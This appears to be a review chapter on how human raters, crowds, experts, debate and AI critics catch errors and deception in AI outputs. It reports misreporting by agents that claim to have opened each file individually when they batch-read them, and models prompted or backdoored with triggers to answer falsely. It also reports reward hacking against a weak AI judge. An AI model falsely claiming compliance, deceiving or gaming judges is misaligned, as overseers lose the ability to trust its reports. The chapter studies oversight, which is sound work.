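| Answering a related question | The question asks for the sum of three factors. The model correctly finds 48, 16 and 128, then adds 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. | Careful comparison of the answer with the question |
| Overlooking an allowed case | The model accepts that a system is superconducting, although the question allows a case in which electrons cannot move between sites. | Knowledge of superconductivity |
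| Using a sound result where it doesn't apply | The model applies a rule about an exploding projectile's centre of mass to the places where the fragments land, although they may land at different times. | Understanding of when the rule holds |

The model made each of these mistakes in all four attempts, so a rater who only compared the attempts would have seen consistent answers and been reassured.

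Looking up a model's source can also falsely reassure a rater. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem resembled a calculation in a published paper, but it concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, while the paper's calculation concerned a five-dimensional one. Two of the weaker agents used the paper's formulas unchanged. A rater without the right background could open the paper, find the same formulas and approve the answer. An expert would know that the formulas had to change. Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert.

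### When the expert's answer is wrong

Experts had supplied the reference answers for those 50 problems. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. The researchers initially thought it had failed several others too, but when they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The agent's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

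Such errors are understandable. One of the researchers took about a day to solve the four-dimensional problem, even though he had co-written the paper it was based on. A domain expert with ten minutes per answer could hardly repeat that work and would have to rely on an existing solution or a general impression.

Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists audit apparent model errors in six widely used physics tests, matching each question to someone with expertise in its subfield. Of the 308 apparent errors, only 19 were real mistakes by the model. In 194 cases the question or its reference solution was faulty, and in 95 the marking was wrong.

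One question, for example, asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four. In another case, an automated scorer wrongly gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. A generalist rater comparing the two expressions by eye could easily make the same mistake.

These proportions don't apply to reference answers in general. In four of the six tests, the auditors looked only at questions that the model had apparently failed in every attempt, which are more likely to have faulty answer keys. But they checked all 50 questions in a condensed matter theory test written by expert researchers, and had to repair 29 and discard one.

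Checking only apparent failures also favours the model, because when the model and the expert make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. The corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high, particularly in the four tests where auditors ignored the answers that matched the key.

Faulty answer keys also affect honesty ratings, because a rater who treats every departure from the key as a falsehood will sometimes mark down a true answer. Training on such ratings would discourage the model from giving that answer. Ansari and colleagues warn developers to expect some of these errors and to use training methods that tolerate them. A developer could also ask the expert to look again whenever a capable model disagrees, as long as somebody also checks a sample of the cases where the model agrees.

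A single expert can miss errors even in a familiar subject. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how research papers on microbes and cancer presented their results. Only two of the AI models found any of the four, and each found just one, a miscalculated percentage. But three of the models found between one and three errors that the human had missed. When several experts listed the papers' limitations, they mostly named different ones. If a rater finds no fault, that is therefore weak evidence that there is none, even when the rater knows the subject well.

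### Firm answers and hidden doubts

A rater who can't check a claim may judge it by how firmly the model states it. In the study by Asad and colleagues, readers favoured the more firmly defended of two deceptive answers in 78% of comparisons. In a separate test, readers also tended to find such answers more confident in tone. The models had rated both how firmly they could defend each answer and how likely it was to be true.

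The readers had no honest option, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a firm falsehood to a hesitant truth. Still, a rater who judges truth by firmness would be relying on something easy to manipulate. In one test, the researchers told the Qwen model to give false answers under two different instructions. The average firmness of its deceptive answers was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they asked it only to appear honest, and 0.85 when they asked for maximum certainty. Its reported belief in those answers stayed below 0.1.

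Qwen's expressed doubt was a better clue to deception than its firmness. The table gives its average reports in a test where nobody asked it for false answers. An AI judge decided which answers were deceptive.

| Qwen's answers | How likely to be true | How firmly it could defend them |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Not deceptive | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Across this test and a version that asked for persuasive answers, the model reported a lower chance of being true for a randomly chosen deceptive answer than for a randomly chosen other answer about 88% of the time. The corresponding figure for firmness was 73%. Readers can see how firm an answer sounds, but they don't see the model's reported chance that it is true unless someone asks for it. A developer could ask for that number and show it to the rater, which would give a generalist some warning about claims that only a specialist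 could check directly.

This extra evidence can also fail. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to give false answers whenever a prompt contained a harmless-looking trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87 of being true, so their reports gave no warning. A model that is mistaken may report equally high confidence.

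### Evidence that the text does not contain

The pharmacist's assistant claimed to have gone through the records one by one. Shin (2026) studied claims like this in *The Compliance Gap*. In a typical case, a user tells an AI agent to open each of 50 files individually, without scripts or other agents. The agent agrees, then reads all the files in one batch and reports on them as if it had followed the instruction. In one set of ten sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 promised to comply every time and never did.

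Shin then asked volunteers without special expertise to judge from the text alone whether an agent had complied, partly complied or falsely claimed to comply. Nine raters judged 29 matched pairs of sessions. Their agreement was slight, with a kappa of 0.13. The agent had complied in 15 cases, and the majority verdict was wrong in all 15.

Shin also offers a theorem to explain why reading the text is not enough. It relies on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that nobody can learn more about a source by processing a message than the message contains. Let *y* be the agent's text and *b* its behaviour, with 1 for following the procedure and 0 for not following it. The best prediction of the behaviour from the text is the average of *b* among sessions with that text, written E[*b* | *y*]. What remains is

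*b* − E[*b* | *y*],

and according to the theorem, no method that uses only *y* can recover this remainder in every case.

Suppose 100 sessions end with the same sentence, "I read each file individually", and it is true in 30 of them. A rater who knows this proportion can call every claim false and be right 70 times. But no rater, however expert, can tell from the sentence alone which 30 claims are true.

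The theorem does not establish how much the text leaves open, which depends on how agents write. If an agent that opens every file tends to mention details that a quick batch summary would miss, the text contains evidence, and an experienced auditor might know which details to look for. The theorem is therefore too weak to support Shin's conclusion that the gap between promise and behaviour is undetectable from text alone. Another of Shin's results also counts against that conclusion. AI judges that read the same texts were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. The texts apparently contained some clues that the human raters did not use.

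If the human raters had been guessing, their most common verdict would have been right in about five of the 15 compliant sessions, or in about two if a verdict needed at least five of the nine votes. It was right in none, which is also the result a rater would get by calling every agent a liar. The raters may therefore have shared a reluctance to believe the agents, in which case response bias would be part of the explanation, along with missing evidence.

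The study had only nine raters and 29 pairs, too few to settle this. It also included no auditors or programmers, and Shin accepts that experts might do better. The agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o, so newer ones may comply more often or describe their work differently.

By contrast, a score based on the log of the agent's actions was right at least 95% of the time when the only question was whether the agent had complied. This is expected, since Shin defines compliance by what the log records, but it also shows why logs are useful. A generalist who can see that the pharmacist's assistant opened only 12 of the 40 files can tell that its first sentence is false without any skill in reading tone or intent.

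A log can show that the assistant opened a patient's record, but not that it compared the dose with the guideline. Shin dealt with this partly by planting errors that an agent should report if it had really checked the files. A developer could similarly add a few wrong doses to test records, with a pharmacologist's help to make them realistic. Raters without medical training could then check whether the assistant found them.

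## Selecting, testing and combining raters

A developer can test the raters as well as the assistant by planting wrong doses in a set of test records, because only some raters will notice the errors. A rater's results on such a test may be a better guide to their skill than a degree or a claim to expertise.

### Claimed expertise

Recruitment platforms let developers filter workers by the skills they list in their profiles. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested one such filter on a small interpretation task, working out whom "they" refers to in Reddit comments. The word can mean a group, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one particular person. Hartmann gave 73 people a short explanation of these categories and ten examples, then had each person classify 48 comments. The reference standard was Hartmann's own labels, which agreed closely with a colleague's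 (kappa of 0.83).

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Crowd workers who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't. Hartmann suspects that many of them did not take "English language" to mean linguistics. If so, the filter failed and the study shows little about the value of linguistic training. The students did better than the crowd workers, even though the crowd workers were native English speakers and the students were not. One student scored 95.7%, more than any other person or AI model in the study. But there were only seven students, and their lead over the crowd workers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

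A poor filter is also expensive. Hartmann kept only 18 of the 41 self-described experts after removing those who seemed inattentive or scored low. This raised the cost of 100 usable answers from about $41 to $93, compared with $69 for the students. The 20 people selected, including two students, averaged 78.5%. That figure is probably too high, because Hartmann used the same answers to select and score them. A developer should choose raters on one set of items and measure their skill on another.

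Some self-descriptions can help predict a rater's accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged whether news texts came from a person or a machine. As a group they couldn't tell, but those who said they were familiar with fake news tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. That accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in accuracy between people, so self-reported familiarity would be a weak basis for hiring raters.

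### Practice with AI text

Recognising AI-written text seems to depend more on practice than on credentials. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies of how well people recognise it. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. In another, experienced peer reviewers struggled to recognise AI-written abstracts about shoulder and elbow surgery.

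Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who were much better at recognizing AI-written text. They first asked five freelancers to identify the AI-written articles in a set of 60, half of which were by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers rarely used language models or never used them for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience.

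| | Four people with little experience | Five frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The frequent users had received no training or feedback. They knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic endings and quotations that all sounded alike. The less experienced people suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

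The study had nine participants and no random assignment, so it cannot show that practice caused the difference. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test. In it, 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of short texts and tried to tell which text in each pair was by a person and which was by GPT-4o. A random half learned after each pair whether they had been right. This group was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others, and improved as the test went on. People without feedback tended to assume that the more readable text was human, and they did worst when they felt most certain.

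How often participants used AI made no significant difference in the Czech study. This seems to conflict with the results for the freelancers, but using AI often is not the same as editing its prose for a living, and passages of about 100 words contain fewer clues than whole articles. Among participants who received no feedback, those who had studied philology also did not differ significantly from those who had studied computer science, though the study included few computer scientists.

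Recognising AI authorship and recognising deception are different skills. A model wrote every output in a rater's queue, so knowing that a text is AI-written doesn't help the rater tell deceptive outputs from honest ones. The word "testament" may suggest AI authorship, but it can appear in an honest answer as easily as in a deceptive one. An editor who knows at once that a chatbot wrote the café reply still has no reason to look at page nine of the lease. Russell and colleagues did not investigate whether the articles were accurate, because accuracy did not seem to be an important clue for their participants.

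Practice can also teach a rater cues that work only for particular models. One frequent user treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro, which used them often, that person's detection rate fell to 17%, from 93% or more in the two preceding tests. It fell to zero when the researchers told the model to avoid typical AI phrasing.

### Testing raters with planted errors

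A developer can test raters for the skill it needs by mixing outputs with known errors into their ordinary work. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with 12 experts, all of whom had taught. The experts watched 12 teaching videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5.

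The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. After discarding eight unsuitable cases, they had 26 errors that a viewer could verify from the video. An expert counted as catching an error if they rated their agreement with the score 1 or 2.

| AI score shown to the experts | Number of scores | Share the experts rejected |
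|---|---|---|
| Planted, too generous | 9 | 51% |
| Planted, too harsh | 17 | 40% |
| All planted errors | 26 | 44% |
| Unaltered and close to the reference standard | 80 | 10% |

Experts rejected 44% of planted errors and 10% of accurate scores, which gives a d-prime of about 1.13, far above the 0.20 for people judging human lies. By the researchers' own measure, which uses the full range of agreement ratings, a planted error received less agreement than an accurate score 77% of the time. These experts could check each score against a video, which people in lie-detection experiments usually cannot do.

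The result also depends on which errors the researchers planted. Experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so a developer who plants only blatant errors will overestimate how well raters catch subtle ones. What the developer asks raters to do also matters. Experts changed their own scores about as often after seeing a planted error (21% of the time) as after seeing an accurate score (17%), so a developer who looked only at the revised scores would have missed much of what they noticed.

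Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video to detect, so their main test couldn't measure how much subject knowledge helps. An error they hadn't planted suggests that such knowledge can be decisive. One biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

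A test for raters of AI honesty would need several kinds of planted fault, such as a wrong dose, an omitted lease clause and a false claim to have read every file. It would also need honest outputs that look suspicious, like the fire warning. A rater might do well on one kind and badly on another, which a single overall score would hide.

Such a test must also be long enough to separate skill from luck. If a rater's true catch rate is 44%, their score on a test with 26 errors will have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points from luck alone, so a rater who catches 54% may be no better than one who catches 44%. Halving that uncertainty takes about four times as many errors. Long tests should be split into several sessions, because participants in *Can Humans Tell?* became less accurate and answered "fake" more often after about 30 items.

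### When groups match experts

A developer who can't find many skilled raters can combine the judgements of ordinary ones. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 American crowd workers rated the articles' accuracy from the headlines and opening lines alone, taking about 36 seconds per article.

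The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When raters could see who had published the article, the average rating from eight crowd workers, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 crowd workers, the correlation reached 0.66. A group of 26 rated the true article higher in 86% of random pairs of one true article and one that wasn't true.

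This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the fact-checkers' average is easier to agree with than a single fact-checker's rating. If the three fact-checkers' ratings varied by similar amounts, the crowd's correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. The result is still impressive for people who had done no research and whose individual judgements were often wrong.

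The crowd succeeded because its members made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. People with more political knowledge, or a stronger habit of analytical thinking, agreed more with the fact-checkers. But restricting a group of 26 to such people did not significantly improve its ratings, because averaging across that many people had already removed much of the noise. Selection did roughly halve the number of people needed to match the agreement between fact-checkers. A developer can therefore spend money on finding better raters or on hiring more of them, at least when their mistakes differ.

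Combining answers also helped in the pronoun study, where the most common answer among the students and self-described experts was right 86.2% of the time, well above any group's average. Experts can also gain from combining their judgements. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, groups of radiologists found more real cases and raised fewer false alarms than their best member. Most of the benefit came from the first nine or so radiologists.

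Later work on news and social media supports the use of crowds but also shows where they are weak. The review *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* is favourable overall. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites evidence that crowds' credibility ratings follow those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts. This is what one would expect if crowds do best where general knowledge is enough. Averaging the guesses of 26 people can't supply specialist knowledge that none of them has, such as how a drug behaves in failing kidneys.

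Crowds may also avoid hard cases when they can choose what to rate. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, publishes users' corrections to misleading posts when raters with different political views find them helpful. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied about 2,250 posts about vaccines and asked 382 people how hard the claims were to check. The harder a claim seemed, the less likely it was to receive a public note. They attribute this to raters' reluctance to make the effort, although their data are observational. Developers can assign outputs to raters instead, but a rater with 15 minutes per task may still put too little effort into the difficult ones.

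### When the majority shares a bias

Averaging cannot remove an error that most raters share, as the generous crowd ratings of empathy showed. If the verdicts are yes-or-no, taking a simple majority can make such an error worse.

In the lie-detection experiments, people recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they mistook 39% of truths for lies. Suppose 101 raters with these rates judge a statement independently, and the developer flags it if at least 51 of them call it a lie. On average, about 47 raters would call a lie a lie, and about 39 would call a truth a lie. Both averages are below 51, so the panel would leave most lies and most truths unflagged.

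| Rule | Lies caught | Truths cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 47% | 61% |
| At least 51 of 101 votes | 27% | 99% |
| At least 44 of 101 votes | 79% | 80% |
| At least 40 of 101 votes | 94% | 51% |

The simple majority catches fewer lies than a single rater does. Its accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths still rises, from 54% to 63%, because it so rarely mistakes a truth for a lie. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think the panel was an improvement, even though it misses almost three-quarters of the lies.

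Lowering the threshold to 44 solves the problem because that number lies between the two averages. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, give the general rule. If *q* is the share of votes needed to raise an alarm, a large group can improve on its members in both respects only if

rate of false alarms < *q* < rate of correct alarms.

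Here the threshold *q* must be between 39% and 47%, but a simple majority sets it at just over 50%. As the group grows, a threshold inside the range brings the group's accuracy close to 100%, while one above the range brings the share of lies the group catches close to zero. A developer needs to know both rates to choose the threshold, and a test with planted errors is one way to estimate them.

Real panels would do worse than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that raters err independently. In the research on human lies, some speakers seemed honest to almost everyone, so raters tended to be wrong about the same statements. A well-written false answer from a model could mislead most raters in the same way. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* makes the general point that majority votes help when people make different mistakes.

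Even a slight correlation does great damage. Suppose that the verdicts of any two raters on lies correlate at 0.1, and likewise on truths. The usual formula for the effective size of a group is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation),

which gives 101 / 11, or about 9. The 101 raters are then worth about nine independent ones, and the best threshold gets only about 60% of lies and 60% of truths right, if the vote shares roughly follow normal curves. Hiring 1,000 raters would hardly change that figure. A developer would gain more from raters who look for different things.

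For example, one of the frequent users of language models paid attention to invented names, another to vocabulary and another to how natural the quotations sounded. When one of them recognised none of the AI articles in the last set of 30, a majority of the five still got every article right. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. A mixed panel of, say, a pharmacologist, a linguist and a careful generalist might have the same advantage in judging medical advice, but no study appears to have tested this for deception by AI. If only the pharmacologist sees an error, the other two could outvote them, so the developer should let one well-supported objection trigger a check.

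Discussion gives that one person a chance to convince the others. According to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, experiments by Nicholas Epley and Nadav Klein found that groups detected lies somewhat better than individuals, but only when members conferred before deciding. Discussion can also lead people to adopt each other's mistakes. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports mixed evidence on social influence, but cites a study in which averaging the conclusions of several small groups produced better estimates than a large crowd of independent individuals. A developer could try having raters confer in small groups and then combining the groups' conclusions, with each rater writing down a verdict before the discussion to preserve a record of early doubts.

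### How many flags are right

The independent panel with a threshold of 44 votes flags 79% of lies and 20% of truths. But deception might be rare in a model's outputs, and then most flags at similar rates would be false alarms. Suppose that 1% of outputs are deceptive, and that a rater flags 80% of those and 20% of the honest ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
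|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |

A rater who catches 80% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones would be right in 80% of flags on a test in which half of the outputs were deceptive. If only 100 of 10,000 outputs were deceptive, the same rater would flag 2,060, and 80 of those flags, or about 4%, would be right. For half of the flags to be right at that rate of deception, the rater would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of honest outputs while still catching 80% of the deceptive ones.

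The experts in the teaching study were more cautious, rejecting 44% of planted errors and 10% of accurate scores. Planted errors made up about a quarter of the scores compared, and nearly 60% of the experts' rejections were right. If only 1% of the scores had been wrong, again only about 4% of their rejections would have been right.

Accuracy can instead rise when easier cases are more common. Hartmann's selected group scored 78.5% on a test with similar numbers of each use of "they". Hartmann estimates that the same people would score 92.3% on ordinary comments, where the easier plural use is much more common. A developer should therefore report how often raters flag deceptive outputs and how often they flag honest ones, then use both rates to estimate how raters will perform on the mix of outputs they will see.

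The rarity of deception also affects the choice of threshold. If 1% of outputs were deceptive, just under a fifth of those flagged by a majority of 51 votes would be deceptive, a far higher share than with the lower threshold. But the majority would miss 73 of the 100 deceptive outputs. As with individual raters, the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Rechecking only the flagged outputs takes less work than having every rater read every output. If a second rater with the same rates independently reviewed the 2,060 flagged outputs, 64 deceptive and 396 honest ones would still be flagged, so about 14% of the remaining flags would be correct. The gain would be smaller if both raters tended to misjudge the same outputs. Giving the second rater evidence that the first lacked, such as the source document or a log of the model's actions, would make shared errors less likely.

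## Debate, written critiques and AI judges as support for human raters

A second rater who sees the lease or the log can correct the first, but someone still has to find the relevant page or entry. Another AI model could search for it, leaving the rater to judge what the model found. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked what kind of person would be good at this judging.

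Irving and Askell focus on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Judging ability may differ from subject knowledge. A judge who could never have found the answer might still follow an argument for it, notice a contradiction, or check a fact once a debater has pointed to it. They add that subject experts don't always have better judgement, citing evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

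Debate could also make poor judgement worse. Debaters do well by exposing a judge's prejudice if the judge will then drop it, but by confirming it if the judge prefers to hear it confirmed. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and misleads those below it. They call this only an intuition, and the threshold might vary from question to question.

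Some researchers hoped to find or train "superjudges", people unusually good at judging debates, as research on forecasting had done with forecasters. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed accurate for years. Even brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' predictions a year or two later. Lie detection is a less hopeful comparison, because people who score well on one test lose most of their advantage on the next. A developer is therefore more likely to be able to build a team of superjudges if judging a debate resembles forecasting than if it resembles detecting lies.

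Irving and Askell posed seven questions for experiments:

1. How well do people judge without selection or training?
2. How can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without knowing the right answers?
3. Does a good judge in one subject also judge well in others?
4. Which kinds of training make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer most reliably?
6. Which rules make a debate easier to judge?
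7. How should people work together to judge better than they do alone?

### How a debate works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the café owner's lease allows her plan, and the judge has not read the lease. A debate could run as follows:

1. The developer gives two models the lease and tells one to argue that the plan can go ahead and the other that it cannot.
2. Both write opening arguments at the same time. One praises the location and the kitchen, and the other quotes the clause on page nine.
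3. Software compares each quotation with the lease and marks the ones that match.
4. Each model reads the other's argument and replies. The first might say that landlords often waive such clauses, and the second might quote a sentence that rules out any waiver.
5. After a few rounds, the judge picks an answer and gives a level of confidence.
6. If the developer is training the models, the one that convinced the judge receives the higher reward.

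The rules therefore reward one of the models for mentioning page nine. The method relies on the hope that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one.

### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In the experiments below, judges chose between two answers, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

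| Study | Debaters | Judges | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 19 people, mostly competitive debaters | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same pool | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 21 trained and selected annotators | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 68 people chosen for their views on COVID-19 | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
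| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Online participants without relevant expertise | 41% (debate group), 51% (consultancy group) | 49% | 58% |

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They took turns as debaters and judges, and learned the right answer after each debate. Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, yet judges did much better than chance.

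Of the judges in the debate experiments, these came closest to having training in rhetoric, and they seemed to differ in skill. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. Luck may explain some of this difference. If the best two judged 18 debates each, someone with a true accuracy of 84% would have a perfect record about 4% of the time, so one such record among 19 people would not be surprising.

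The judges' mistakes also suggest what training might achieve. When they got a human debate wrong, they had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of cases and stopped after a single round in 25%. Rhetoric and style had swayed them in only 8%, or about two debates. Patience and attention would therefore have prevented more errors than greater skill at spotting rhetoric, at least among people who already knew how debaters argue.

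Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories but replaced the human debaters with AI models. They trained 30 annotators and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with other people's and who explained their reasons well. They made this selection without using the right answers, as Irving and Askell had hoped would be possible. But they did not report how the nine rejected annotators would have done, so it is unclear whether they kept the better judges or just the more conventional ones.

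Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Combining up to six judges' verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Judges also differed less after debates than after consultancies, so debate may reduce the need to find exceptional people. The selected annotators did at least as well as Michael and colleagues' competitive debaters, but the two groups judged different debaters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of training in debate.

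### Claims on which judges already have opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 instead of science fiction stories, because nobody has strong views about a story they haven't read. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. After a debate, accuracy rose by about seven percentage points in both groups. After a consultancy, it rose by five points among the sceptics and fell by more than seven among people with mainstream views.

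Consultancy did harm because judges often followed the adviser whether or not the adviser was right. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, but those who started with the right answer still switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Domain knowledge might have protected them, but holding mainstream views did not, since the mainstream group abandoned 60% of their correct answers when the adviser was wrong.

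Debate also improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

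*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the most recent experiment, has a weaker result than its title suggests. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, which made a related false statement more plausible. Each participant read one short debate. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no statistically significant difference.

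The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its percentages correspond to 92 people, 53 of whom ended up with the right answer. If all 92 had chosen their final answers by coin toss, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. The debate clearly weakened some false beliefs, but it may not have left people able to recognise the truth.

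Groups did better, reaching 65.3% accuracy when Carro and colleagues combined participants' verdicts after a debate and weighted them by confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Each participant judged only one debate, so the study cannot show whether some people were consistently better judges.

The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look too good, because a consultant is wrong half of the time and an ordinary assistant is not. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. All the questions in these experiments had factual answers, and none asked whether a reply was condescending or flattering. None of the experiments compared psychologists or linguists with other judges.

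### Persuasive debaters and critics

Khan and colleagues tested whether a second persuasive model would only add to the confusion of a rater who can't see through the first. They generated up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model found most convincing. With an AI judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, whereas more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. Selecting arguments this way helped debaters on the right side more than those on the wrong side.

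Genuine quotations were important to this result. When the researchers removed them, AI judges became less accurate because a debater on the wrong side could lie more easily. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they decided mostly on the basis of quotations. In two-thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. If nobody could check the claim being debated, the model with the more persuasive account would probably win.

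A model's own errors can also bias a debate. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue better for positions that match what they already believe. This helps the judge when the model's belief is true and misleads the judge when it is false. The paper suggests telling human judges about this tendency, but judges could not learn from such a warning whether the model's belief was true.

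A further risk is that debaters can learn a judge's weaknesses during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. In one version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so six votes in its favour gave the solver a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

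Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With one, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. But in early trials, critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but prevented critics from explaining some points fully. The experiment had no human judges. People might be less impressed by length, but a tired rater could mistake a long list of objections for a strong one.

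### Written critiques

Much of a debate's benefit may come from a single objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic tasks and found that removing the later rounds of debate made no measurable difference. A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the pairings where debate failed, judges did far less of their own checking after a critic had spoken.

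A written critique uses the same idea to help a person. The model quotes the parts of an answer it considers faulty and explains each problem, and the rater checks the comments. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It only checked whether a file's address began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. Spotting this flaw takes experience, but a programmer can confirm it with one test once the critic has described it.

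To test CriticGPT, an AI critic, OpenAI paid contractors to hide bugs in model-written programs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did, even though the contractors who planted them had tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. On naturally occurring errors, contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred CriticGPT's to human ones 63% of the time.

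McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software and to the difficulty of the bugs. An AI critic can help with all three because it doesn't tire and can supply facts that the reviewer lacks.

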